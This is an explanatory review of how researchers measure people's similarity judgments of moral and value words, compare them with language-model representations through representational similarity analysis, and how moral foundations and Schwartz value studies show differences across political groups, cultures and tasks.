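# How human similarity judgments of moral words vary across cultures, languages and political groups

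## How similarity between moral words is measured and compared with a language model

Psychologists study what words mean to people partly by asking how close two words, such as loyalty and purity, are in meaning. One person's answer about one pair is a similarity judgment. The judgments for every pair in a list form an arrangement of the words, with similar words closer together. A language model, a program that learns to predict words from large amounts of text, stores each word as a list of numbers, and the distances between these lists form a second arrangement. Researchers compare the two arrangements to find out whether the model organises a subject as people do.

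*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses axes built from short moral scenarios and finds that the internal states of models separate moral topics much as human labels on ordinary text do. It concludes that models encode moral concepts in a way "isomorphic to human judgment", meaning that the two have the same structure. This would require people to share one structure. If Britons and Brazilians, conservatives and liberals, or even two neighbours arrange the same moral words differently, no model can match them all, and "human-like" can only mean similar to the people who supplied the answers. How serious this problem is depends on the size of the differences, which depends in turn on what each study asked people to do.

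### Four ways of asking

The most direct way to measure similarity is to have people rate pairs of words. Coelho, Hanel and colleagues (2018), in *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations*, gave 109 psychology students 16 value words, among them equality, wealth and social order, and had them rate each pair's similarity on a slider from 0 (completely different) to 100 (extremely similar). A list of n words makes n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 16 words required 120 ratings, and the full set of 57 values from which they came would have required 1,596. Coelho and colleagues expected participants to get bored long before finishing the full set. Kriegeskorte and Mur (2012), in *Inverse MDS*, point out that participants cannot see their earlier ratings and may be using the scale differently by the end of a long session.

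Some studies ask participants to choose between words, so they don't have to decide what a number on a rating scale means. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, showed people a target word with two others beneath it and asked which of the two was closer to it in meaning. Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025), in *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, used a similar task in which participants see three words and pick the odd one out. But a single choice carries little information, and there are many triplets to cover. Iaia and colleagues' 40 German nouns formed 9,880 triplets, which they split among 40 participants at 247 each. No participant answered enough questions to produce a full set of similarities, so the results describe the group as a whole, which limits what they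 can show about how individuals differ.

Sorting is quicker because the participant places each of the n words only once, in as many piles as seem right. But one person's sorting is a crude measure. If loyalty and authority are in the same pile, they count as identical, and purity and wealth, in other piles, count as equally different from them. Researchers get graded similarities only by adding up many people's sortings.

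Participants can give graded similarity judgments quickly by arranging words on a screen. They drag similar words closer together, and each move sets the distance from one word to all the others. *Perceived similarity as a window into representations of integrated sentence meaning* (Arana, Hagoort and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work showing that rating the same items pair by pair takes five to six times as long. Because the screen is flat, however, someone who thinks that loyalty resembles authority in one respect and fairness in another may find no position that reflects both similarities. To address this, Kriegeskorte and Mur propose having each participant arrange many smaller subsets of the items. An algorithm then combines all the arrangements into one set of distances, which need not fit on a plane.

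Whichever task a study uses, similarity judgments also depend on the other items in the list. Kriegeskorte and Mur give the example that cat and dog can seem more alike when a bird is added. They also note that people may judge Korea more similar to China than China to Korea. Arana and colleagues attribute the list's effect to people relying on the features that distinguish its items. Purity and loyalty would presumably seem closer in a list that also included wealth and pleasure than in a list of only virtues. This makes raw similarity values hard to compare between studies that use different lists.

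When the word list is the same, different tasks give similar results for everyday objects. Suresh and colleagues took 30 names of tools and reptiles and compared three estimates of their similarity: triplet choices by American online workers, pair ratings by other American online workers, and lists of features that Dutch-speaking students in Belgium had produced years earlier. Distances between words in one source accounted for 72 to 96 per cent of the variation in distances in another. However, almost any method in any language will place tools far from reptiles. Moral words are not so sharply divided, so there is less reason to expect different tasks to agree on them.

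### From answers to a matrix

Each of these tasks produces a similarity matrix, a table with one row and one column for each word, where each cell gives the similarity of two words. (Many papers use dissimilarities instead, which give the same information on a reversed scale.) A matrix can hold one person's judgments, a group's average judgments, or a model's similarities. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) turns a matrix into a map on which similar words lie close together, by moving points until the distances between them fit the table as well as possible. The fit is rarely perfect. Coelho and colleagues report a misfit, or "stress", of 0.14 for their 16 values in two dimensions, against a recommended limit of 0.24. Maps are easy to read, but the full matrix is better for comparison with a model because a map loses some of the information.

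A model's matrix can come from its internal numbers. The researcher takes each word's embedding, the list of numbers that stands for the word and that the model learned from the contexts in which the word occurs, and computes the cosine of the angle between two such lists:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two words' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them, is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and negative when the angle between them is larger than that. A large model updates a word's embedding at each layer based on the surrounding text, so each word has many embeddings and researchers must choose which to compare. Iaia and colleagues used each model's input embeddings, which don't depend on context. When a model split a word into pieces, they averaged the embeddings of the pieces.

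Researchers can also treat the model as a participant by giving it the same instructions as people and recording the ratings or choices it outputs. Suresh and colleagues did this with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and several other models. Each task produced a similarity structure fairly close to the human one, but the structures agreed less across tasks than the human structures did. A claim about a model's similarity structure may therefore hold only for the task used to measure it. These models are several generations old, so the result may not apply to current ones.

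Training can also bring a model's answers closer to human judgments while barely changing its internal similarities. In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) used 251,334 crowd-sourced moral judgments of everyday actions to train four models to prefer the human answers. The models' accuracy on held-out judgments rose to between about 0.69 and 0.78, but the correlation between their internal similarities and the human ones hardly changed from its starting value of 0.05 to 0.06. A different method, which trained the internal similarities directly, raised the correlation to between 0.24 and 0.28. The low starting correlation doesn't measure how models arrange moral vocabulary, because the items were actions and the human similarities were calculated from moral labels, not from people's ratings of how alike two actions were.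 But the results are a good reason to check whether the model matrix in any comparison was built from internal numbers or from answers.

### Correlating two matrices

There is no obvious way to compare an embedding directly with a person, because the individual numbers in the embedding have no counterparts in a person's mind. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) introduced the method of that name (RSA) to address the same problem in comparing brain recordings with computer models. RSA builds a matrix for each system that compares every pair of items in a shared set, then correlates the matrices, so the two systems need only the items in common.

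In an invented example, the words harm, fairness, loyalty and purity make six pairs. The most similar pair gets rank 6 and the least similar gets rank 1.

| Pair | Human rank | Model rank | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harm–fairness | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| harm–loyalty | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| harm–purity | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| fairness–loyalty | 5 | 6 | −1 | 1 |
| fairness–purity | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
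| loyalty–purity | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 4. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference in ranks and n is the number of pairs. Here it is 1 − 24/210 = 0.89. The correlation would be 1 if the two orders were identical and −1 if one were the reverse of the other.

Suppose a second invented group ranks the same pairs 4, 1, 5, 3, 2, 6, making loyalty and purity the closest pair. The squared differences from the model's ranks then add up to 18, and the correlation falls to 0.49. The same model matches the first group well and the second only moderately. The two groups also happen to correlate with each other at 0.49.

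A value of 0.89 is weak evidence of a match when it comes from only four words. Each word appears in three of the six pairs, so the pairs are not independent observations. A common test shuffles the word labels of one matrix and counts how often the shuffled matrix matches the other at least as well as the original did. But four words have only 24 possible orders, so even a perfect match would occur by chance at least 1 time in 24.

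Studies usually compare the ranks of the distances, because there is seldom reason to expect a model's distances to be proportional to people's. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) recommend assuming only that the two sets of distances fall in the same order. When one matrix has many ties, as a single person's pile sorting does, they prefer Kendall's tau-a to Spearman's correlation, which tends to give a matrix with many ties a higher score than a more detailed one.

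Real correlations are lower than the invented one. For their 40 nouns, Iaia and colleagues obtained 0.53 with word2vec and 0.51 with fastText, older systems that give each word one fixed embedding. Two versions of the language model BERT gave 0.37 and 0.24, and GPT-2 gave 0.14. The researchers then removed from the embeddings whatever tracked concreteness, or how far a word names something one can see or touch. They found that much of the match depended on concreteness, and not on the other features they tested, such as word length and frequency. Concreteness was the one dimension on which the study showed that people and models agreed, but it hardly varies in a list like loyalty, purity, harm and fairness, because moral words are almost all abstract. A good correlation for mixed nouns therefore does not guarantee one for moral words.

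A model can agree with people on single items but disagree on how those items relate to each other. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models came fairly close to people on surface ratings of sentences, but the correlations between models and people under RSA were substantially lower, and lower than those between people.

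### Moral foundations, and meaning versus worth

Much of the research on moral words takes its vocabulary from moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and colleagues developed to explain why moralities around the world differ yet share themes. The best-known form of the theory has five foundations. Care concerns suffering and kindness, and harm is its violation. Fairness covers justice, rights and reciprocity. Loyalty means standing by one's group, authority covers leadership, deference and respect for tradition, and purity means keeping body and soul from contamination. The theory holds that these concerns have an innate basis everywhere, but that cultures build different virtues on them and groups weigh them differently. *When morality opposes justice* (Haidt and Graham, 2007) proposed, as a first approximation, that American liberals value virtues based on care and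 fairness, while conservatives value virtues based on all five foundations. *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009) reports a similar contrast in people's "endorsement and use" of the foundations.

Endorsement is how important or right a person finds a value, which is separate from what the person takes the word to mean. Two people may both understand loyalty as standing by one's own side even when it requires sacrifice, and both judge it similar to authority, although one admires it and the other regards it as an excuse for cover-ups. Or both may value fairness above everything else, but one means equal shares and the other means reward in proportion to work. (In 2023 the developers of moral foundations theory split fairness into equality and proportionality.) A similarity matrix could reveal the disagreement about what fairness means, but not the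 one about whether loyalty is good. An instrument like the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which Graham, Nosek and colleagues (2011) developed in *Mapping the Moral Domain* to measure how far people endorse each foundation, would detect only the disagreement about loyalty.

What a moral word means to people and how much they value what it names may still influence each other. Haidt and Graham write that conservatives have many concerns that liberals "simply do not recognize as moral concerns". If that is right, some liberals may judge purity to be close in meaning to cleanliness, while some conservatives may judge it closer to duty. A difference in how much people value purity would then affect the similarity matrix.

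Pakizeh, Gebauer and Maio (2007), in *Basic human values*, measured how closely relatedness in meaning tracks similarity in importance. In their third experiment, 48 students at Cardiff University rated how important various values were as guiding principles in their lives, and then how far the two values in each pair were "related in meaning", both on scales from 0 to 3. The more related two values were, the smaller the gap in their importance, but the correlation was only −0.26, or about 7 per cent of shared variation. Coelho and colleagues call the association modest and cite it as a sign that meaning needs study in its own right. Pakizeh and colleagues had predicted a negative correlation and used it to check that their question about meaning was valid. The figure is rough, because four-point scales weaken correlations and opposites such as humble and independent can count as closely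 "related" when nobody would call them similar. Even so, the correlation is far too weak for one measure to stand in for the other.

Reaction times from the same experiment are better evidence than the correlation that the meanings of value words can be separated from the motives behind them. In the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's model, ten types of value form a circle, with compatible motives side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Students rated the second value of a pair faster when it was near the first on the circle, or across from it, than when it was in between. They were also faster when the two values seemed more related in meaning. Both effects remained when Pakizeh and colleagues analyzed them together, so neither meaning nor motive alone explains the whole pattern.

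Importance ratings are easily confused with similarity judgments because they can also be turned into maps. A researcher can correlate the ratings across people and apply multidimensional scaling (MDS), which places values that the same people tend to prize near each other. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) compares people and models using maps of this kind. It derives one map from people's questionnaire responses on Schwartz's ten values and another from the model's, then shifts, rotates and rescales the model's map to fit the human one (Procrustes analysis). A high "Values Similarity" score means that importance ratings are related to each other in models much as they are in people. Two values can be close on such a map because the same people care about both, even if nobody thinks the words have similar meanings.

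## What moral questionnaires and judgment experiments show

Most of the evidence that groups differ in their moral outlook comes from questionnaires and judgment tasks, and nearly all of it concerns what people endorse. Participants in the best-known studies never judge whether loyalty and purity are alike. The studies still bear on similarity judgments, because some answers show what a person takes a word to mean, and because researchers have used the correlations between answers to describe the structure of a group's morality. That structure looks much like a similarity matrix, though it isn't built from similarity judgments.

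### Four studies of liberals and conservatives

Many claims about a moral divide between left and right go back to *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations*. The paper groups care and fairness as "individualizing" foundations, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity as "binding" foundations, which tie people into groups and roles. It tested in four ways the hypothesis that liberals rely mainly on the individualizing foundations, while conservatives rely on both kinds about evenly.

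In the first study, 1,613 volunteers on the research website Project Implicit rated how relevant 15 considerations, such as whether someone had been denied his or her rights, were when they decided whether something was right or wrong. The more conservative the volunteers were, the less relevant they rated care and fairness and the more relevant they rated the other three foundations. With age, sex, income and education held constant, the standardized coefficients for political identity averaged 0.25 in size, where 0 means no relation. The difference was one of degree, since people across the spectrum rated care and fairness as very relevant and liberals on average did not dismiss the other three.

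The second study asked 2,212 people in the United States how much they agreed with concrete statements, such as that chastity is still an important virtue for teenagers. Conservatives again scored higher on the binding foundations, with coefficients of 0.67 for loyalty, 0.62 for authority and 0.57 for purity, and lower on care (−0.32) and fairness (−0.43). But when the same study asked about relevance, the coefficient for loyalty was only 0.11. One of the loyalty statements was that the government should favour the nation's own people even at some cost to people elsewhere, so part of the larger gap may concern nationalism. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well answers to items on the same topic agree with each other, was also only 0.24 for the four loyalty statements. Researchers usually want at least 0.70, so it is hard to say what the four statements measured together.

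In the third study, visitors to another website said how much money they would need to do things such as kick a dog in the head or renounce their citizenship. Conservatives demanded more than liberals to violate the binding foundations. Contrary to the prediction, they also demanded slightly more to violate care and fairness once the researchers controlled for religious attendance and other background differences (coefficients of 0.06 and 0.07). The researchers explained this by proposing that conservatives are more reluctant to trade away any moral rule. That is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the result.

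The fourth study is the most useful for questions of meaning because it looked at how people used moral words. It compared 69 sermons from Unitarian churches, which are liberal, with 34 from Southern Baptist churches, which are conservative. The researchers counted words from a list of 295 words and word stems, each assigned to a moral foundation. Raters who did not know which church a passage came from then read 3,281 uses of the 23 words that differed most in frequency between the two groups. They scored a passage 1 if it supported the foundation, −1 if it rejected it and 0 if it was unclear.

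| Foundation | Share of words, Unitarian | Share of words, Baptist | Support score, Unitarian | Support score, Baptist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.44% | 0.26% | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Fairness | 0.22% | 0.10% | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| Loyalty | 0.52% | 0.22% | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Authority | 0.46% | 0.98% | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Purity | 0.25% | 0.64% | 0.54 | 0.74 |

Contrary to the prediction, Unitarians used loyalty words more than twice as often as Baptists did. But Unitarians often used these words to question group solidarity or to praise independence, so relying on word counts alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about their endorsement of loyalty.

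The word "war" also differed in meaning between the Unitarian and Baptist sermons. Most of the 78 Unitarian uses referred to the war in Iraq. None of the 18 Baptist uses did, and they tended to describe a war between heaven and hell. If the same congregations had judged similarities, Baptists might have placed "war" nearer to "sin" and Unitarians nearer to "violence". This is an incidental finding about one word in two denominations, but this kind of difference would change a similarity matrix, and the ratings and money questions in the other three studies could not have detected it.

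### One word, two kinds of fairness

The relevance ratings and agreement statements became the two halves of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari, Haidt and colleagues replaced it with a second version, the MFQ-2. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, the kind of society most participants in psychology studies come from.) They drew on 25 populations, and the largest of their three studies had 3,902 participants from 19 populations, who answered in their local languages. In PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures*, the researchers caution that participants had to be educated enough to complete the surveys online.

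The main change in content was to split fairness into equality and proportionality. Equality covers equal treatment, an equal say, equal opportunity and identical shares. Proportionality requires rewards and punishments to match people's effort, merit or guilt. Atari and colleagues stress that the two are not opposite ends of one scale, since a person can want both merit rewarded and less inequality.

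The original questionnaire could give the same fairness score to people who understood fairness as equality and people who understood it as proportionality. *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* reports that people on the left give priority to care and especially equality, while both sides value proportionality. The older finding that liberals care more about fairness may therefore have been largely about equality. Researchers who use the revised questionnaire count proportionality among the binding foundations, whereas the original fairness foundation was grouped with care.

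Loyalty may need dividing as well. *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) analysed answers to the original questionnaire from 11,496 people in five studies and found that none of the previously proposed models fitted well. Its own model treated loyalty to clan and loyalty to country as separate factors, because answers about one did not simply follow answers about the other. It also divided purity, though researchers dispute whether purity is a single factor. People might judge "loyalty" similar to care if the word makes them think of family, but similar to authority if it makes them think of their country. A questionnaire average or a bare word list would not show which meaning a participant had in mind.

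### Whether scores mean the same thing in different groups

Researchers can compare groups' scores only if the questionnaire works in the same way in each group. They call this property measurement invariance, and they test it with a model of how people answer an item:

x = τ + λF + e

Here x is the answer and F is the person's underlying endorsement of the foundation. The loading λ is how much the answer rises when F rises by one unit, the intercept τ is the expected answer when F is zero, and e is everything else that affects the answer.

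The weakest form of invariance requires that the same items belong to the same foundations in both groups. If the loadings are also equal, researchers can compare how much endorsement varies within each group and what it correlates with. To compare averages, they need equal intercepts too. Suppose people in two countries care equally about authority, but in one country politeness pushes every answer about respect up by half a point. The raw averages would then differ even though endorsement is the same.

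The original questionnaire often failed these tests:

- A study in 27 countries used a 20-item version in the countries' official languages. As the review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* relates, the five-factor model did not converge, meaning that the fitting procedure never reached a usable solution.
- Iranians and Americans differed in their pattern of answers, so that, according to Atari and colleagues, nobody can compare their raw scores directly.
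- Among Black and White Americans the loadings matched but the intercepts did not, which rules out comparing the two groups' averages.

*The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* reaches a more favourable conclusion than the 27-country study, using a short form of the same questionnaire in 30 societies. The two studies disagree less than they seem to. The same five factors fitted both WEIRD and other societies, but the loadings, which measure how strongly each item is related to its factor, differed between the two. In the first of the four studies described above, loadings did match between Americans, Britons and a mixed group from other countries, but all the participants were volunteers on the same website.

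An invariance test can fail because people understand an item differently, because the translation is poor, or because groups have different habits in using a rating scale, and the test cannot distinguish these causes. Passing does not guarantee a shared meaning either, since two groups could read "purity" differently and still answer all the purity items consistently. Invariance is a condition for comparing how strongly groups endorse the items, but it provides only indirect evidence about similarity judgments.

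The revised questionnaire, the MFQ-2, does better, and Atari and colleagues report good reliability and validity across cultural contexts. One of their methods was alignment, which finds the solution with the fewest large differences in loadings and intercepts between groups, without requiring them to be identical. *The immorality of too much money*, a later study in 20 nations, used the MFQ-2 and gives alphas for each country. In Argentina they were 0.86 for care, 0.84 for equality, 0.70 for proportionality and 0.68 for purity. In Belgium they were 0.88 for care and equality, and 0.68 for proportionality and purity. Even in the revised version, then, the purity items are less consistent with each other than the care items are, which may partly explain the weaker correlations for purity.

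Large surveys sometimes find only small cultural differences. Atari and colleagues describe an earlier comparison in which participants from South, East and Southeast Asia were more concerned than Western participants about loyalty and purity, and only very slightly more about the other three moral foundations. The effects were small enough that differences within a culture, such as those between political camps, could be larger. But all the participants had answered in English on a Western academic website, which probably made the groups look more alike than the populations they came from.

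### Values that go together and words that are alike

Researchers can also correlate importance ratings across people, as they do for maps of values. The resulting table has the same form as a similarity matrix, but the numbers in it can be quite different, as in this invented example. Four people rate the importance of four values from 0 to 5, then rate the similarity of two pairs of words from 0 to 100.

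| Person | Loyalty | Purity | Kindness | Compassion | Similarity of loyalty and purity | Similarity of kindness and compassion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 90 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 20 | 95 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 15 | 85 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 15 | 90 |

The importance ratings for loyalty and purity have a correlation of 1, because people who rate loyalty a point higher also rate purity a point higher. Perhaps a religious upbringing encourages both. Yet all four people think the words have little in common, and give them an average similarity of 15. The importance ratings for kindness and compassion have a correlation of 0, because everyone rates both highly and the remaining one-point differences follow no pattern. The average similarity of these two words is 90.

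One person can judge how similar two moral words are, but a correlation between importance ratings requires several people and depends on how much their ratings differ. If nearly everyone in a group gives purity the same rating, purity can hardly correlate with anything, whatever the members think the word means.

A network analysis of liberals and conservatives in two American samples and one from New Zealand is the closest questionnaire research has come to comparing moral structures. Each point in the network was an item from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. A line between two points represented the correlation between people's answers to those items after controlling for their answers to all the others, and the method removed the weakest lines. An algorithm then grouped closely connected items into clusters. The researchers used the adjusted Rand index to measure how well these clusters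 matched a division into individualizing and binding items, where 1 is a perfect match and about 0 is no better than chance.

| Sample | People | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2008 | 854 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| United States, 2016 | 679 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| New Zealand, 2011 | 2,572 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

In all three samples, liberals' answers divided more cleanly into the two families. Conservatives' clusters more often mixed them, for instance by grouping fairness items with loyalty items. One explanation, from moral foundations theory, is that conservatives draw on all five foundations when they judge, which would connect their answers to all five, while liberals can think about care and fairness without bringing in loyalty or purity. People who called themselves neither liberal nor conservative had networks about as connected as the conservatives', so the liberals may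 be the unusual group.

The clusters make liberals and conservatives look more different than the underlying connections do. In the 2008 sample, the average connection between care and fairness items was 0.07 for liberals and 0.06 for conservatives. The average connection from either of these to loyalty was 0.02 for liberals and 0.04 for conservatives. An algorithm that must put every item in a cluster can turn such small gaps into quite different groupings. Liberals also showed a clearer separation between the two families in every sample on a separate measure, which compared the strength of connections within and between the families without using the clusters. The general finding is therefore more secure than any particular cluster, especially since the conservative clusters were often unstable when the researchers resampled the data.

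Rating habits could also explain the difference between conservative and liberal networks. Some people rate almost everything highly, which makes all the items correlate. Zakharin and Bates included a general factor in their model partly for this reason. If this habit varies more among conservatives than among liberals, conservative networks would look more connected even if both groups organised their values the same way.

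Education made less difference than the researchers expected. They predicted that people with a university degree would show the typical pattern of their political camp more strongly, because education gives people practice in connecting their beliefs to an ideology. In the two American samples, the clusters of educated liberals did divide more cleanly than those of less educated liberals. In New Zealand, both groups of liberals matched the theoretical division perfectly, though the educated group had stronger connections within each family. Conservatives showed no consistent pattern, and in two of the three samples the more educated conservatives had more divided clusters, contrary to the prediction.

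These networks suggest the hypothesis that conservatives would judge fairness and loyalty to be closer in meaning than liberals would. They cannot confirm it, because they describe how members of a group differ from one another, and no single member need organise the values that way. Pakizeh and colleagues found only a weak relation between shared importance and relatedness in meaning, which is a reason to expect any carry-over to similarity judgments to be small.

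### Agreement about concrete wrongs

Moral foundations theory is mainly about intuitions, people's quick reactions to an act, but the questionnaires ask people to reflect on their own principles. *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* acknowledges this gap and describes relevance ratings as "self-theories about moral judgment". A person's theory may be wrong, or it may reflect what people on their political side usually say.

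In 2022 the polling company YouGov showed 1,598 people in the United Kingdom and 2,375 in the United States pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing, and asked which was worse or whether they were about the same. One pair compared a man who lied about how many days he had taken off work with a man who punished his dog by leaving it out in the rain. Each person judged six pairs, drawn from 74 violations that each belonged to one moral foundation.

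The researchers used these choices to estimate how severe each group found each violation. In its simplest form, leaving aside the "about the same" answers, the model is

log(P(j is worse) / P(k is worse)) = αj − αk

where αj and αk are the severities of violations j and k. If the severities are equal, people choose each violation half the time. If j is one unit more severe, they choose it about 2.7 times as often as k. The researchers let severity vary with political identity and estimated the correlation between groups across all the violations.

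In 2023 YouGov repeated the exercise with 2,321 Americans, using items from the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire instead of the violations. Participants chose the item they agreed with more or found more relevant to their moral thinking. The format was the same, so a difference between the results must come largely from what people were comparing.

| Groups compared | Concrete violations, UK | Concrete violations, US | Questionnaire items, US |
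|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| Strongly left and strongly right | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.05 |

People on the left and right ranked the concrete violations in almost the same order. Even those at the two extremes agreed considerably, although the British estimate is imprecise (95 per cent interval 0.26 to 0.89) because only 4.5 per cent of the British sample placed themselves at either end. Rankings also differed little by vote, with a correlation of 0.98 between people who had voted to leave the European Union and those who had voted to remain, and 0.95 between Trump and Biden voters in 2020. By contrast, strong liberals' and strong conservatives' answers to the questionnaire items had almost nothing in common.

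Conservatives still gave somewhat more weight to loyalty violations and less to care violations, but both sides considered the care violations worse on average. Ideology had no clear relation to judgments of purity violations, contrary to one of the theory's best-known claims. An earlier study had found a strong relation when 416 Americans aged 18 to 40 rated similar violations one at a time. The newer samples deserve more weight because they were larger and nationally representative, but the question is not settled.

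The contrast between the two kinds of item is probably somewhat exaggerated. The violations ranged from fairly trivial to very serious, and their estimated severities varied much more than the strengths of the questionnaire items. A small difference of opinion can reorder items that are close together, but groups easily agree on the order of items that are far apart, just as nearly any similarity task separates tools from reptiles. The violations were also apolitical, and the fairness examples mostly concerned proportionality, which both sides value. Groups would presumably agree less on a list that included abortion or flag-burning.

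Moral foundations researchers could accept much of this. The 2009 paper already described the differences between liberals and conservatives as neither binary nor absolute, and *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* examined how people exaggerate them. A bigger problem for the theory is that the foundation an act violated explained only 38 per cent of the variation in severity in the UK and 31 per cent in the US, so most of what made one act worse than another lay outside the five categories.

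For similarity judgments, the low agreement on abstract items may matter more than the high agreement on concrete ones. Given an item about showing a lack of respect for authority, one participant may imagine a child being rude to a parent and another a soldier disobeying an order. *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* makes the related point that the effect of ideology depends on which group a question is about. If liberals and conservatives imagine different cases, some of their apparent disagreement about the importance of authority is a disagreement about what the word covers. A list of single words such as loyalty, purity and authority gives participants even less context than the questionnaire does. Agreement about the dog left in the rain is therefore weak evidence that liberals and conservatives would arrange moral words the same way. Severity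 ratings also don't measure similarity, since two people can find a theft and a betrayal equally bad without thinking them alike.

### Sex, age, religion and culture

Political identity predicts endorsement better than most other personal characteristics do. In the relevance ratings of *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations*, the coefficients averaged 0.25 in size for politics, 0.09 for sex, 0.08 for income, 0.06 for education and 0.05 for age. These averages over five foundations could hide a larger difference on one of them, and the volunteers' median age was 29. In the paired comparisons, people of different ages, sexes, races, incomes and education levels also ranked the concrete violations much alike, but they agreed less about the questionnaire items.

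Religion is harder to separate from politics, particularly for purity. When the researchers included religious attendance in their analysis of the money questions, the coefficient for politics was 0.42 for loyalty and 0.31 for authority, but only 0.11 for purity. Some of the apparent political difference over purity may therefore reflect how often people attend services. Religious traditions can also disagree about what morality applies to. *Culture and morality* (Wu, Ma-Kellams and colleagues, 2025) summarises several studies in which Protestants gave moral weight to thoughts about immoral actions, while Jewish participants held that a person's moral standing depends on actions.

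The same review describes a cultural difference that is close to a difference in meaning. When researchers asked people which behaviours count as immoral, Westerners more often chose harmful acts such as murder and discrimination, while Chinese participants more often chose uncivilized ones, such as disrespecting parents or making loud noises. The question is about which behaviours the word covers, and people can answer it without saying how much any value matters to them. Chinese participants might therefore judge "immoral" to be closer to "rude" than Westerners would, and Westerners might judge it to be closer to "cruel". Translation may explain part of the difference, because the usual Chinese word for "immoral" may not apply to the same behaviours as the English one.

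## Studies that ask people directly how similar moral words are

To test directly whether cultures or political groups differ in how similar they find moral words, researchers would ask members of each group to judge the similarity of the same list of words, build a similarity matrix for each group, and correlate the matrices. None of the studies below does all of this. One covers two countries but doesn't compare their answers, and one covers two political parties but uses few moral words. The others treat Americans mostly as a single group, or ask about something other than similarity.

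### Similarity judgments and Schwartz's circle

The most extensive evidence comes from Coelho and colleagues, who ran seven studies with 1,086 people in the UK and Brazil. They wanted to know whether people's understanding of values follows the circle in Schwartz's model. The model covers 57 values in ten types, and the types fall into four quarters:

- Self-transcendence covers concern for others, as in equality, social justice and being helpful.
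- Conservation covers order and restraint, as in obedience, social order and respect for tradition.
- Self-enhancement covers personal success and status, as in wealth and ambition.
- Openness to change covers independence and new experience, as in freedom and an exciting life.

Schwartz's model arranges values in a circle, with self-transcendence opposite self-enhancement and openness to change opposite conservation. Data from 80 countries support the model, but in that research people rated how important the values were to them, not how similar the values were to each other. The quarters of the circle also don't match the families of moral foundations theory. Schwartz puts loyalty in the same quarter as equality, while moral foundations theory groups it with authority and purity.

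In the first study, the one with 16 values and 120 pairs, the researchers averaged each pair's ratings and used MDS to turn the averages into a flat map. The low stress meant that a flat map suited the ratings, but the values could still have been in quite different places from those in Schwartz's model. To check, the researchers gave each value a target position in its quarter and used Procrustes analysis to match the map to the targets as closely as possible. The fit is

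r = √(1 − m²)

where m² is the squared distance that remains between the two maps, on a scale where 0 means a perfect match and 1 means no match at all. The first study's fit was 0.86, which leaves an m² of 0.26.

The fit could not reach 1, because all the values in a quarter shared one target position and participants had no reason to treat them as identical. Even an unrelated map would score above 0, because the procedure finds the best possible match. The numbers are therefore more useful for comparing tasks than for measuring how right Schwartz was.

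| Study | Task | People | Fit to the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rate pairs of 16 values | 109, UK | 0.86 |
| 2 | Rate pairs of the ten value types | 111, UK | 0.89 |
| 2 | The same | 69, Brazil | 0.92 |
| 3 | Rate 57 values against the ten types | 156, UK | 0.80 |
| 4 | Rate 57 values against the four quarters | 107, UK | 0.68 |
| 5 | Place 57 values on the model's two dimensions | 167, UK | 0.73 |
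| 5 | The same | 86, Brazil | 0.72 |
| 6 | Sort 57 values into piles | 129, UK | 0.49 |
| 7 | Arrange 57 values on a screen | 152, mostly UK | 0.71 |

Unlike the other tasks, sorting produced a map with one wide dimension instead of two. Self-transcendence and conservation values lay together at one end, and self-enhancement and openness values at the other. Equality and obedience therefore ended up in the same region, although the circle puts them in different quarters. Coelho and colleagues interpret the dimension as a division between values that concern other people and values that concern one's own life. They also suggest that sorting may blur distinctions, since some people make only a few piles while others make many. Comparing a model with the human arrangement of these words would give different results depending on the task used to produce that arrangement.

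The arrangement task produced a complete map for each participant, so the researchers could also test how well each person's map fit the circle. The fit was better than chance for 90 of the 152 participants (59 per cent). Fit had no clear relation to age, sex or the importance people gave to any of the ten value types, but it rose with education, with a correlation of 0.28. Education may give people a finer understanding of values, or more educated people may find the words easier. Either way, two countries or parties could appear to understand values differently when their samples differ only in schooling.

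The same participants also rated how important each value was to them, and the researchers built a second map from those ratings. The importance map and the similarity map matched at 0.74. This result is not directly comparable to the weak relation that Pakizeh and colleagues found between meaning and importance, because they compared ratings of pairs of values, while the 0.74 compares two maps based on 152 people's answers, where much of the individual noise cancels out. The analysis of importance ratings also used restrictions from earlier research on the circle, which may have helped the match. Similarity and endorsement probably share a broad layout, with helping others on one side and getting ahead on the other. But a fit of 0.74 leaves a mismatch (m²) of 0.45, which is too large to predict a particular pair's similarity from importance ratings.

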